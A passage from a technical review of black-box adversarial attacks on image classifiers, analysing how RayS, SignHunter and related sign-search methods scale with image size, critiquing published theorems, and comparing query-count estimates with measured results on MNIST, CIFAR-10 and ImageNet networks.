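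The gradient combines the directions toward all the other classes, whereas the search only has to find the shortest path to one of them. Converging to the gradient sign is therefore not always best for an attacker. A real network's slopes also change along the ray, so the two-class theorem is at best a guide to behavior near one part of the boundary.

### SignHunter, a similar search with scores

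The comparison with FGSM goes back to SignHunter, a score-based attack that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. SignHunter starts from a sign vector and flips all its signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, down to single entries. It queries the loss at distance ε and keeps a flip if the loss does not fall. Hierarchical RayS flips blocks in the same order but compares boundary radii instead of losses.

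Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM after 2^(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) queries, which is between 2n and 4n. By then, the attack has flipped each entry individually. Two sign vectors that differ only in entry i have slopes that differ by 2|aᵢ|, and the steeper one has the right sign for that entry. Once all the signs are right, the attacker can take FGSM's step.

The theorem requires that differences in the loss approximate its slope well, or at least rank the sign vectors in the same order. SignHunter measures these differences over the full distance ε, so the loss has to be nearly linear across the whole range of allowed changes. The proof for RayS relies on much the same assumption.

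An attacker who sees scores already knows the loss of the current vector, so each comparison takes one new query, and flipping the signs one by one takes n + 1 queries instead of 6n. The search is also easier to start, because the attacker can compare two directions even if neither reaches the boundary, so there is no equivalent of an infinite radius.

A loss value can in principle provide much more information than a label. If all gradient entries had the same known size, the loss would give the exact number of wrong signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a lower bound of n/log₂(n + 1) queries for an attacker who learns this number from each query. The bound is 265 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 8,750 for a 224 × 224 image. But real gradient entries vary in size, and methods that rely on this count are fragile. In a test with 80 entries of only two sizes, one such method stopped after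 51 queries with four signs still wrong.

In practice, SignHunter needs far fewer queries than its theorem allows. The table shows its results on undefended networks for 1,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the smaller bound for each dataset as an L2 distance, which is converted here into a change per input value.

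| Dataset | Input values n | Change per value | Success rate | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.3 | 100% | 11 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.11 | 96% | 1,064 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.047 | 93% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.009 | 79% | 692 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.05 | 98% | 579 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.01 | 77% | 1,986 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 bound, FGSM succeeded on 68% of the images and SignHunter on 79%. SignHunter begins testing single signs only after about 4,000 flips. Since its successful attacks averaged 692 queries, at least four in five must have finished before that point. SignHunter thus outperformed FGSM mostly without recovering the gradient sign. Some of its lead may come from images on which it completed a full pass and started again from the altered image, which makes it a multi-step attack.

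SignHunter also came close to a stronger white-box attack, PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD lowered the accuracy to 45.7%, while SignHunter lowered it to 47.2% with 5,000 queries per image, too few for a full pass.

### How many signs an attack needs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also tested FGSM with the correct signs for a chosen percentage of the gradient entries and random signs for the rest. When the largest 30% of entries had the correct signs, FGSM fooled MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on about 70% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. These tests used the larger bounds in the table.

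Since half of the random signs are also right, about 65% of all signs were right in this test. The cosine with the gradient sign was only about 0.3. The result depends on which signs are right, and under a linear loss one can work out by how much. Write

w(s) = (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

for the share of FGSM's rise in the loss that a sign vector s achieves. The radius along s is the radius along the gradient sign divided by w(s). If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% of them account for 58% of the denominator, so the radius is about 1.7 times that of the gradient sign. Knowing a random 30% of the signs would give a share of only 0.3, and a radius 3.3 times as long.

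A ray search therefore succeeds when w(s) is at least the gradient sign's radius divided by ε. If FGSM needs only a tenth of the permitted change, a tenth of its effect is enough, but the search has to get nearly every important sign right when FGSM only just succeeds. This fits the experiment, where partial knowledge of the signs was much less effective at the smaller bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

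A rough estimate for ResNet-50 shows that a search can fool an undefended network without matching the gradient sign closely. The white-box attack in Cheng and colleagues' tests needed an average L2 distance of 1.94. If the loss were linear and the gradient entries normally distributed, the gradient sign direction would reach the decision boundary at a radius of about 0.006. At ε = 0.05, a search would then need only about an eighth of the change in loss that FGSM produces. It could get this with 56% of the signs right, if the right signs fell equally often on large and small entries.

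Ray search can match FGSM more easily on undefended networks than on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training increases the perturbation FGSM needs, so a partly correct sign vector is less likely to reach the decision boundary within ε.

### Theorem 1 and random sign vectors

SignHunter's proof compares loss values, which a label-only attacker cannot see. Liu and colleagues therefore offer two theorems for attacks that see labels. In Theorem 1, which they present as a guarantee for naive RayS, an attacker draws m sign vectors independently and uniformly from all 2ⁿ. For any target cosine ζ between 0 and 1 and any failure probability δ, they state that there is a constant C ≥ 1 such that, if

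m ≥ ln(1/δ) · exp(C·n·ζ²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, one or more of the vectors has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient. They conclude that naive RayS finds a well-aligned direction if it has enough queries.

But each candidate in RayS differs from the current best in one entry, so the candidates are not independent draws. After 1,000 flips on a 224 × 224 image, every candidate still agrees with the all-ones starting vector in more than 99% of its entries, while an independent draw would agree in about half. A guarantee for independent draws does not apply to such a search.

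Theorem 1 also leaves out what makes the greedy search effective. Under a linear loss, RayS keeps every sign it corrects and finishes after about 6n queries. The theorem's independent draws keep nothing from earlier draws, and the number required grows exponentially with n.

The proof has a gap as well. It begins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms. Applied to the cosine between a random sign vector and the gradient, it gives

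P(cosine ≥ ζ) ≤ exp(−nζ²/2).

Liu and colleagues then set this probability, p, equal to exp(−C·n·ζ²/2) for some C ≥ 1. The chance that all m draws miss the target is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−pm). To make that chance small, one needs to know that p is not too small, and this requires a lower bound on p. Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound, which holds even if p is zero. (The last line of the proof also drops the factor of ½ from the exponent, but this is harmless because it only increases the required number of draws.)

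The probability can be zero. The following counterexample does not come from the paper. Suppose the gradient, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0, …, 0). A sign vector scaled to length 1 has entries of ±1/√n, so its cosine with the gradient is ±1/√n. The maximum is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a 224 × 224 image, so no number of draws can reach a cosine of 0.1.

Theorem 1 also fails for less extreme gradients. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the gradient sign has a cosine of about √(2/π), or 0.80, with the gradient, and no other sign vector has a higher one. The theorem guarantees any cosine below 1, so it fails for a target of 0.9. A correct version would need a condition on the gradient, for example that all its entries have the same absolute value.

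The gradient with one nonzero entry also shows that a sign vector can be a good attack direction despite a low cosine with the gradient. Half of all sign vectors have the right sign at that entry. Their cosine with the gradient is tiny, but w(s) is 1, so under a linear loss each is as good as the gradient sign.

### Theorem 2 and the hierarchical search

Theorem 2 concerns hierarchical RayS, and its conclusion is about the gradient sign itself. Liu and colleagues define the influence of a set of entries as the sum of the absolute gradient entries in it. At each stage j, the search accepts some of the blocks it tests. The selection error ηⱼ is the amount by which the influence of the accepted blocks falls short of that of the most influential block. Let u be the gradient sign, d the final search direction and G the largest absolute gradient entry. The theorem is

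u·d ≥ (|a₁| + … + |aₙ| − η₁ − η₂ − …) / G.

Dividing by n turns the left side into the cosine between d and the gradient sign. Without any selection error, this cosine is at least the average absolute gradient entry divided by the largest. This bound equals 1 only if all the entries have the same absolute value.

The following calculation is also an independent check. Liu and colleagues found that gradient entries on 1,000 ImageNet images follow a nearly normal distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average absolute entry is 0.80σ, and the largest of 150,528 entries is about 4.6σ. The guaranteed cosine is therefore only about 0.17, which corresponds to just under 59% of the signs being right. For a CIFAR-10 image, the guaranteed cosine is about 0.21. If the right signs in the ImageNet image fell equally often on large and small entries, the radius would be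 almost six times that of the gradient sign. So even if its proof were sound and the search made no errors, Theorem 2 would not establish that the search recovers the gradient sign on such images.

The proof depends on how a block's influence relates to the change in loss when the search flips the block. Liu and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the size of that change, one proportional to the influence and one to the block's length. From these they conclude that the change increases with the influence. The two bounds do not imply this, and gain cancellation, which they describe in the same paper, contradicts it. In the earlier four-value example, the first pair has an influence of 5 and the second pair an influence of 2. Flipping the first pair makes a finite radius infinite, while flipping the second leaves the radius unchanged.

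Influence also does not depend on whether the current signs are right. If a search starts at the gradient sign and all gradient entries have the same size, it rightly rejects every flip, so the influence of the accepted blocks is zero at each stage. The selection errors at successive stages are then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the total influence. They add up to nearly all of it, so the guaranteed cosine is close to zero, although the true cosine is 1. Liu and colleagues assume that the selection errors stay small, but by this definition they can be large because the signs are already correct.

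The last step of the proof does not follow, even with no selection error. It assumes that the accepted blocks together contain all the influence except the sum of the errors. For the gradient (4, 3, 2, 1), the most influential half is the first pair, and the most influential quarter is the first entry. A search that accepts exactly these blocks makes no selection error, but together they contain only 7 of the total influence of 10.

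The remaining entries keep their initial signs. The proof assumes these signs are random, so their contribution averages to zero, but RayS always starts from the same all-ones vector.

In Lemma 2, a supporting lemma, the boundary radius is inversely proportional to the rise in the loss between the clean image and the boundary. This fails in a linear two-class model, where that rise is c along every ray and so cannot determine the radius. The proof instead uses the rise over a fixed small step, which gives the formula for ρ(s). It also assumes that only the true class and one other class have non-negligible probabilities, so it does not cover cases like the three-class example.

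Under the linear approximation, the simpler argument for single flips already gives a stronger result: a hierarchical search that reaches single entries with a finite radius and completes one pass over them ends at the gradient sign, with a cosine of 1. With typical budgets on a 224 × 224 image, the search stops long before it completes that pass, and Theorem 2 does not establish how well vectors made of larger blocks can match the gradient.

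### Alignment and success in experiments

Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine between the search direction and the gradient sign, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. For hierarchical RayS, the cosine rose with the number of queries, which they take as confirmation of Theorem 2. The cosine for DPAttack stayed higher than for both RayS and ADBA.

The rise shows that the search tends to correct more signs than it makes wrong. The linear model also predicts this, since flips that shorten the radius usually correct important signs, so the measurement does not support Theorem 2 in particular. It also does not show that the cosine approaches 1. Liu and colleagues plotted the curves after a linear fit, which can hide where a curve levels off. The fit also gives two versions of DPAttack different starting values, although both begin with the same direction.

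High alignment may also be rare because successful attacks stop early. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tracked how closely SignHunter's vector matched the gradient sign and kept the last value for each image once the attack had succeeded. The average improved less at the larger bounds because most attacks there had succeeded within the first few queries. A low final average can therefore reflect easy targets as much as a poor search.

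The success rates are better evidence that RayS can match FGSM. In Liu and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, hierarchical RayS succeeded on 89.5% of 200 images with a limit of 1,000 queries, and on all of them with a limit of 5,000. FGSM cannot exceed 100%, so RayS with the higher limit does at least as well on this network.

This success came without exact recovery of the gradient sign. With 5,000 queries on a 224 × 224 image, Chen and Gu's search cannot divide the image into blocks smaller than about 37 values, and the largest gradient entries change sign over much shorter distances.

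FGSM is a modest benchmark. For example, its success rate against Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's undefended CIFAR-10 network was 68%. It did better in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, but there it changed each pixel value by about five times the usual bound on ImageNet.

The argument from a perfect success rate does not apply to hardened networks. With a limit of 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of the images for Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network and on 20.5% for their CIFAR-10 network. Their comparison covers only label-only attacks, so it does not show whether FGSM would have fooled these networks more often.

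## Why the query cost need not grow with dimension

Recovering every sign of an arbitrary n-dimensional gradient takes at least n queries, but label-only attacks often succeed on large images with a few hundred because they need only slightly more right signs than wrong ones. The margin they need depends on the perturbation bound ε. If ε stays fixed as the image grows, the number of queries can be independent of n.

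### How much a label can reveal

The answer to one query carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer the attacker could have predicted with 99% confidence carries 0.08 bits.

Suppose the attacker wants 55% of the signs right, which is a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient sign. The share of all 2ⁿ sign vectors that agree with a given one in at least 55% of their entries is roughly 2^(−0.0072n). The factor 0.0072 is 1 − H(0.55), where

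H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. After k queries the attacker can end on at most 2ᵏ different sign vectors. Every possible gradient sign has to lie close enough to one of them, so 2ᵏ must be at least 2^(0.0072n). This gives a minimum of about 22 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 1,090 for a 224 × 224 image. For any small cosine c, the minimum is about c²n/(2 ln 2), or 0.72c²n.

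The counting argument doesn't provide an attack that reaches this minimum, but random probes come fairly close. Their average has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient after about 0.016n queries, according to the cosine formula for Sign-OPT's estimate. That is a little over twice the minimum. Flipping one sign at a time is much slower, because raising the share of correct signs from 50% to 55% means visiting a tenth of the entries. At the rate assumed earlier, this takes about 0.6n queries, or 1,800 on the small image and 90,000 on the large one. Each of these counts is proportional to n.

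### What random guessing costs

An attacker could also draw sign vectors at random until one is good enough. With 3,072 input values, about one vector in 67 million has at least 55% of its signs right, so an even chance of finding one takes about 5 × 10⁷ draws. With 150,528 values, an even chance takes about 10³²⁹ draws.

Since 67 million is about 2²⁶, an attacker who could choose the best possible questions would need only 26 answers for the small image. The figure of 22 leaves out a correction that matters less as n grows. Random guessing wastes so many queries because the attacker can predict nearly every answer. A guess with a one in 67 million chance of success yields less than a millionth of a bit of information.

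For the same problem, an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, Liu and colleagues print a figure of 1.5¹³ draws, which is less than 200. This is probably a misprint, since their Theorem 1 gives 1.5 × 10¹³ when its constant C is set to 1, as they set it. Even that number is about 300,000 times too high, mainly because the proof omits a factor of ½. Restoring the factor gives about 3 million draws, which is too low by a factor of 14 because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound on the chance of success.

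### A lower bound for other classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke use the same kind of counting argument to bound the number of queries needed to attack a whole learning algorithm. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the algorithm, but not which examples the classifier was trained on. The attacker submits inputs and receives yes-or-no labels. After the last query, it must choose a rule that assigns every possible input a change of L2 length at most ε.

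The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause at least half as many errors as one who knows the classifier completely. The attacker has to manage this for 99% of training sets. Let P be the largest probability, over random training sets, that any single fixed rule is good enough, and let κ be the allowed chance of failure. The theorem is

number of queries ≥ log((1 − κ)/P).

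If every fixed rule works for only a tiny share of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs many answers to find out which rule to use. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as high entropy of the decision boundary. In the sign-vector example, P is one in 67 million and the bound is 26 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke's first application shows that a high query cost does not require a high dimension. The data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class, and the classifier gives every point the label of its nearest training example. They prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, although each input has only two coordinates. The boundary at each place depends on the training examples nearest to it, so labels from one stretch give almost no information about the boundary further along.

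In Głuch and Urbanke's second application, the two classes are concentric spheres in n dimensions, and the bound for quadratic neural networks does grow with dimension, in proportion to n. They suggest that linear classifiers, and perhaps ordinary neural networks, are much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers. With two classes, a linear classifier has the same gradient sign at every input, so an attacker who has learned the signs once can use them on every image.

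These bounds do not directly apply to ray search. Ray search attacks one image at a time and can keep querying until it succeeds, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must prepare for the whole distribution in advance. Głuch and Urbanke say that the number of queries needed for a single input is a separate question.

### Holding the perturbation bound fixed

The counts for sign vectors so far are for a fixed cosine as n grows. But an attack succeeds when the radius falls to ε, whatever the cosine is then. The calculations below, which do not come from the papers, show what changes when ε is fixed instead.

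Take two classes and a linear loss with gradient a, and let the label change once the loss has risen by c. Write ‖a‖ for the L2 length of a. The L2 distance from the image to the boundary is then D = c/‖a‖. A move of ε per input value along the sign vector s changes the label if ε(a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) is at least c, or equivalently if

(a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / ‖a‖ ≥ D/ε.

For a random sign vector, the left side has mean zero and variance one, whatever n is. If no small group of entries dominates the gradient, it also has nearly a normal distribution. The chance that a random sign vector succeeds is therefore about

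Q(D/ε),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Dimension enters this formula only through D.

| D/ε | Chance that one random sign vector succeeds | Draws for an even chance | Fewest answers that could guarantee success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 510 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 22,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 million | 22 |
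| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 700 million | 30 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of one over the chance in the second column, rounded up. It assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's signs in advance.

The normal approximation fails if one entry holds nearly all of the gradient. The left side of the condition is then always close to 1 or −1, so a random guess succeeds half the time when D is below ε and never when D is well above it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of success is at most exp(−D²/(2ε²)) for every gradient, and this bound doesn't contain n either.

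The formula is consistent with the exponential cost of random guessing at a fixed cosine. Dividing the success condition by √n shows that the cosine between s and the gradient has to be at least D/(ε√n). If D and ε stay the same while n grows, the required cosine shrinks as 1/√n. Substituting it for c in the information limit of 0.72c²n gives

0.72 · (D/ε)²

queries, and n cancels. To keep the required cosine at 0.1 while adding input values, one would have to move the boundary further and further away.

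### Flipping blocks at a fixed bound

A greedy search that flips blocks has the same property. Suppose the search divides the vector into K equal blocks and flips each one whose contribution to the sum is negative. If the gradient's signs are independent of one another, the average size of a block's contribution is about √(2/π) · ‖a‖/√K. After the pass all K contributions are positive, and the total is √(2K/π) · ‖a‖. The attack succeeds once this reaches (D/ε) · ‖a‖, which takes

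K = (π/2) · (D/ε)²

blocks, again without n. Larger images simply have more values in each block. Gain cancellation is severe in such blocks, but the search can afford it because the cosine it needs is falling at the same rate.

Flipping single entries does not scale as well. Each flip affects only one of n values, so the search has to visit about 1.25 · (D/ε) · √n entries. This number grows with the square root of the dimension even when D stays the same.

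For ResNet-50, we can take D to be 1.94, the white-box distance from Cheng and colleagues' tests. With ε = 0.05, D/ε is then about 39 and the required cosine is 0.1. The table assumes ten queries per binary search. For blocks, it also counts the coarser stages before the one with K blocks and assumes independent signs, for which about a quarter of the flips at each stage succeed.

| Method | Approximate number of queries | Estimate for ResNet-50 |
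| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sign vectors | 0.69/Q(D/ε), for an even chance | 10³²⁹ |
| Flipping one sign at a time | 7.5 · (D/ε) · √n | 113,000 |
| Flipping blocks | 11 · (D/ε)² | 17,000 |
| Information limit | 0.72 · (D/ε)² | 1,090 |

RayS did far better than this on ResNet-50. Its median of 296 queries in Chen and Gu's test is below even the information limit. The comparison is rough because the distance of 1.94 is an average over different images, but D would have to be about half as large to bring the limit down to 296. Each of the 999 wrong classes adds a boundary that a guess might cross, but together they can lower the limit by only about ten queries (the base-2 logarithm of 999), which is too few to explain the gap.

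One possible explanation is that the network isn't linear. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of starting directions, the signs of Gaussian noise changed ResNet-50's label at a median radius of 0.341. In a linear model with D = 1.94 and 999 wrong classes, such a direction would have less than one chance in 100,000 of crossing a boundary by that radius. The real boundary is evidently much closer in random directions than the linear model predicts, at least for large changes. The formulas are therefore more useful for predicting how the number of queries scales than for predicting the number itself.

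The other explanation is that the gradient's signs are not independent. The information limit applies to an attacker who must handle every possible arrangement of signs. If most real gradients have patches of equal sign, an attack that tries patches first can use far fewer queries. In an extreme example from Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, all gradient entries have the same size, and the starting vector is right in the first half and wrong in the second. SignHunter then has every sign right after its first three flips, whatever the size of the image. A label-only search can try the same three flips and needs one binary search at the end.

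It helps to separate the number of input values, n, from the number of dimensions the attacker searches, k. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) does this in experiments that keep images at 224 × 224 but confine the perturbation to subspaces of different dimensions. For a linear loss, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/n of the gradient's squared length, so the nearest boundary point within it is about D · √(n/k) away, where D is the distance to the boundary in the full space. Searching over blocks also confines the perturbation to a subspace, and does better than a random subspace if the gradient tends to have one sign within each block.

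### More pixels and larger pixels

Whether the cost grows with image size therefore depends on how D changes as the image grows. The formulas can be worked out for two simple ways of adding input values.

In one case, the new values leave D unchanged. This happens if the classifier ignores them, for example when they form a border around the picture. It also happens if the classifier uses them all but its gradient keeps the same L2 length, spread over more entries. Either way, random guessing needs exactly as many queries as before. When the gradient spreads out, however, the radius along the gradient sign shrinks as 1/√n, so the extra values help an attacker with access to the gradient.

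In the other, someone enlarges the image by replacing each pixel with a k × k square of copies, and the classifier averages the copies before doing anything else. Each original pixel's gradient entry is then split evenly among k² entries. The sum of the absolute entries stays the same, and so does the radius along the gradient sign. But the L2 length of the gradient falls by a factor of k, so D grows by a factor of k, which is the square root of the growth in n.

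Enlarging the image doesn't change the picture or the classifier's decisions, but it makes random guessing exponentially harder, because the random signs of the copies mostly cancel when the classifier averages them. If D/ε was 3 on the original image, doubling the width and height makes it 6, and an even chance of success takes 700 million draws instead of 510. Enlarging the image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 raises D/ε to 21 and the number of draws to about 10⁹⁷.

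A search that flips all the copies of a pixel together needs no extra queries, because every direction it tries has the same radius as the corresponding direction on the original image.

RayS divides the flattened image into strips rather than square blocks of copied pixels, so for RayS this holds only in the early stages. When a 32 × 32 image is enlarged to 224 × 224, the strip edges line up with whole rows of original pixels through stage 5, so RayS tries the same 63 directions on both images. From stage 6 on, the strips on the large image separate copies of the same pixel, and RayS uses some queries on differences that the classifier averages away.

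The table compares the two ways of adding values. The middle column assumes that the gradient spreads evenly over the new values.

| | D unchanged | Pixels copied and averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radius along the gradient sign | falls as 1/√n | unchanged |
| Random sign vectors | unchanged | exponential in n |
| Flipping one sign at a time | grows as √n | grows as n |
| Flipping blocks | unchanged | unchanged if the blocks follow the copies |

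### How D changes in trained networks

Real networks do not have to average copied pixels, and there is evidence that ordinary training does not teach them to. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) studies how a network's gradient depends on the number of input values, n. It first corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that the effect of FGSM grows in proportion to n, which assumes that the average size of the gradient entries stays constant as n grows. Researchers normally initialise a network so that each neuron's output has about the same variance however many inputs it has, which requires the typical weight to shrink as 1/√n. The combined effect of changing all n inputs is then proportional to √n.

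Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds at initialisation for a wide range of deep networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The L2 length of the gradient of a class score does not depend on n, while the sum of its absolute entries grows as √n. The architecture hardly matters, because the standard initialisation compensates exactly for the number of paths through the network. The proof assumes that the ReLUs switch off half of the neurons regardless of the weights, and it does not cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNet. Layers that average neighbouring values make the gradient smaller than the theorem predicts.

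If the score margins also stay the same, a gradient of constant L2 length leaves D unchanged. Training could change this. To test whether it does, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues copied adjacent pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, then trained separate networks of nearly identical structure for each size. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals, so the theory predicts that the sum of the absolute gradient entries will be eight times as large.

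After ordinary training, this sum did grow in proportion to √n. The networks also became more vulnerable to PGD at a bound of 0.0008, about a fifth of one 8-bit brightness step, while their accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Averaging would have had the opposite effect. The copies of a pixel contain no new information, yet the trained networks apparently respond differently to each one, much as they did at initialisation. For such networks, the calculation with unchanged D is the better guide, even though the images have only been enlarged.

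As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased the strength of adversarial training, the dependence on n weakened and eventually disappeared. They conclude that this training "effectively recovers" the original image size, because the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same for every size. A network that treats the copies as one pixel is the averaging classifier from the previous calculation, for which D grows as √n. Random pixel noise should therefore become much less effective against networks with strong adversarial training as the images grow, while a search over suitable blocks should not.

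The measurements support this conclusion only indirectly, because gradient length alone does not determine D. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes their gradients ten times as long, but the margins also grow tenfold and the boundary does not move. The PGD results avoid this problem, but they measure the distance to the boundary along the best direction, whereas the number of queries that random guessing needs depends on D.

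Real photographs also contain detail that copied pixels don't add. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 and compared networks trained on the originals and on shrunken versions. Vulnerability depended on n in much the same way as before. But with adversarial training, the original images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones, so the network was using the extra detail. Changing the resolution can therefore change the classifier, and neither simple calculation fully describes this effect.

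### What Theorem 5 counts

Liu and colleagues offer their own account of how query cost depends on dimension. Their Theorem 5 compares the fixed halves of RayS and ADBA with the runs of DPAttack, the stretches of equal sign in its starting vector. Suppose the gradient sign consists of K contiguous blocks B₁ to B_K, each with a single sign, and write |B_k| for the number of values in a block. Let γ_k be the number of runs that overlap block B_k. According to the theorem, up to constant factors,

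- a search over fixed halves needs at least log₂(n/|B₁|) + … + log₂(n/|B_K|) steps,
- a search over runs needs at most γ₁ + … + γ_K steps.

A step here means expanding one node in the search tree. Each node is a group of values that the attack flips together. Liu and colleagues use expansions as a proxy for queries because each expansion takes at most a fixed number of queries.

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to cut the vector down to the length of the block. On a 224 × 224 image, it takes 8 halvings to reach a block of 588 values and about 17 to reach a single value. If each block overlaps only one or two runs, the theorem seems to imply that a search over runs is many times faster.

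The bound for fixed halves counts the same steps repeatedly. The search finds two neighbouring blocks through almost the same sequence of halvings, and it makes the shared halvings only once. Take eight input values whose gradient signs alternate, so that every block has length one. The theorem's sum is 8 · 3 = 24, but the whole tree has only 15 nodes. Under a linear loss, a search that starts from a finite radius has every sign right once it has tested all the nodes. On a 224 × 224 image with blocks of length one, the sum is about 2.6 million, and the tree has about 301,000 nodes. The bound is loose by more than a constant factor, because the tree has about 2n nodes and n log₂ n eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2n.

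The bound for runs has a different problem, which is that it is smallest when the starting vector has few runs. The all-ones vector is a single run, and every γ_k for it is 1. But a search that can only flip that run can reach only two sign vectors, so it cannot recover a gradient sign with both positive and negative entries. DPAttack flips whole runs and cannot correct only part of one. It is therefore not enough that each block contains part of a run with a single gradient sign, which is the reason given in the proof for dividing no further.

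The problem is common on real images. Liu and colleagues count more than 50,000 blocks in the true gradient sign, but only about 20,000 runs in even the finest starting pattern. They take the smaller number as a sign of efficiency, but a search over whole runs cannot recover the full gradient sign when there are fewer runs than blocks, and the theorem is supposed to measure the cost of that recovery.

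### How fragmented the gradient is

To support Theorem 5, Liu and colleagues note that runs of equal sign are short among the largest 2% of gradient entries, about one entry long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. They call this "Intrinsic Gradient Shattering".

If the signs were independent and random, stretches would average two entries. An average near one means either that neighbouring signs alternate more often than they would by chance, or that the largest entries are so scattered that each counts as its own stretch.

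With blocks of one or two values, the logarithm in the theorem gives 16 to 17 steps per block for fixed halves, while the measured number of runs per block is close to 1. The first number is the logarithm of the image size, not a count of queries made by an attack. The second is close to 1 by construction, because a block of length one lies inside exactly one run, whether the starting vector is white noise or a carefully chosen pattern.

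The fragmentation also matters less to an attack than it might seem from these numbers. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 2% contribute only about 7% of the rise in loss that FGSM achieves. A search could get all of those signs wrong and still come close to FGSM if the rest were right.

For ResNet-50, the block formula with independent signs gives a rough estimate of K = (π/2) · 39², or about 2,400 blocks, to bring the radius below ε. Even DPAttack's coarsest pattern has about 6,000 runs, which is enough to do this but far too few to reproduce the gradient sign.

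## Measured query counts on small and large images

If the number of queries in a block search depends on the number of blocks and not on n, RayS should need about as many queries on a large image as on a small one. The published measurements fit this prediction, but nearly all of them change the network and the pictures as well as n.

### RayS on four undefended networks

Chen and Gu ran the original comparison in 2020. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images on each of four networks, with at most 10,000 queries per image, and stopped each attack once the radius fell below ε. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were small, with seven layers and accuracies of 99.5% and 82.5%. ResNet-50 and Inception V3 are standard ImageNet networks. The table gives n for each network's usual input size.

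| Network | n | ε | RayS, median queries | RayS, average queries | RayS, success | HopSkipJump, success | Sign-OPT, success | OPT, success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 47 | 107 | 100% | 91.2% | 62.8% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 343.5 | 793 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 60.1% | 31.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 0.05 | 296 | 574 | 99.8% | 19.9% | 36.0% | 14.2% |
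| Inception V3 | 268,203 | 0.05 | 370 | 748 | 98.9% | 23.7% | 39.9% | 21.9% |

From the CIFAR-10 test to the ResNet-50 test, n grows by a factor of 49, but RayS's median query count falls by 14% and its average by 28%. These figures cover only successful attacks, but RayS failed on just two images in each test, so leaving out the failures has little effect. The other attacks did much worse on the larger images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's average rises from about 1,050 on CIFAR-10 to 8,160 on ResNet-50.

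ResNet-50 and Inception V3 are the fairest pair to compare in the table because they share the same dataset and ε. From ResNet-50 to Inception V3, n grows by a factor of 1.8 and RayS's median query count grows by a quarter. The other three attacks all succeeded slightly more often on Inception V3 despite its larger input, so image size alone cannot explain both results.

### What else changed with the dataset

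The bound for ImageNet was 1.6 times the bound for CIFAR-10, which makes the large images easier to attack. Under the linear model of the previous section, the number of queries a block search needs is proportional to 1/ε². By that rule, RayS's median on ResNet-50 would have been about 770 queries at the CIFAR-10 bound, a little over twice the CIFAR-10 median.

The distance D from the image to the boundary also differs between datasets. Cheng and colleagues measured it with a white-box attack on networks for all three datasets. The table combines their averages with Chen and Gu's bounds and the previous section's estimate of 11 · (D/ε)² queries for a block search. The two papers may have used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

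| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box L2 distance D | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.94 |
| D/ε | 3.3 | 3.3 | 39 |
| Estimated queries for a block search | 120 | 120 | 17,000 |
| Measured median for RayS | 47 | 343.5 | 296 |

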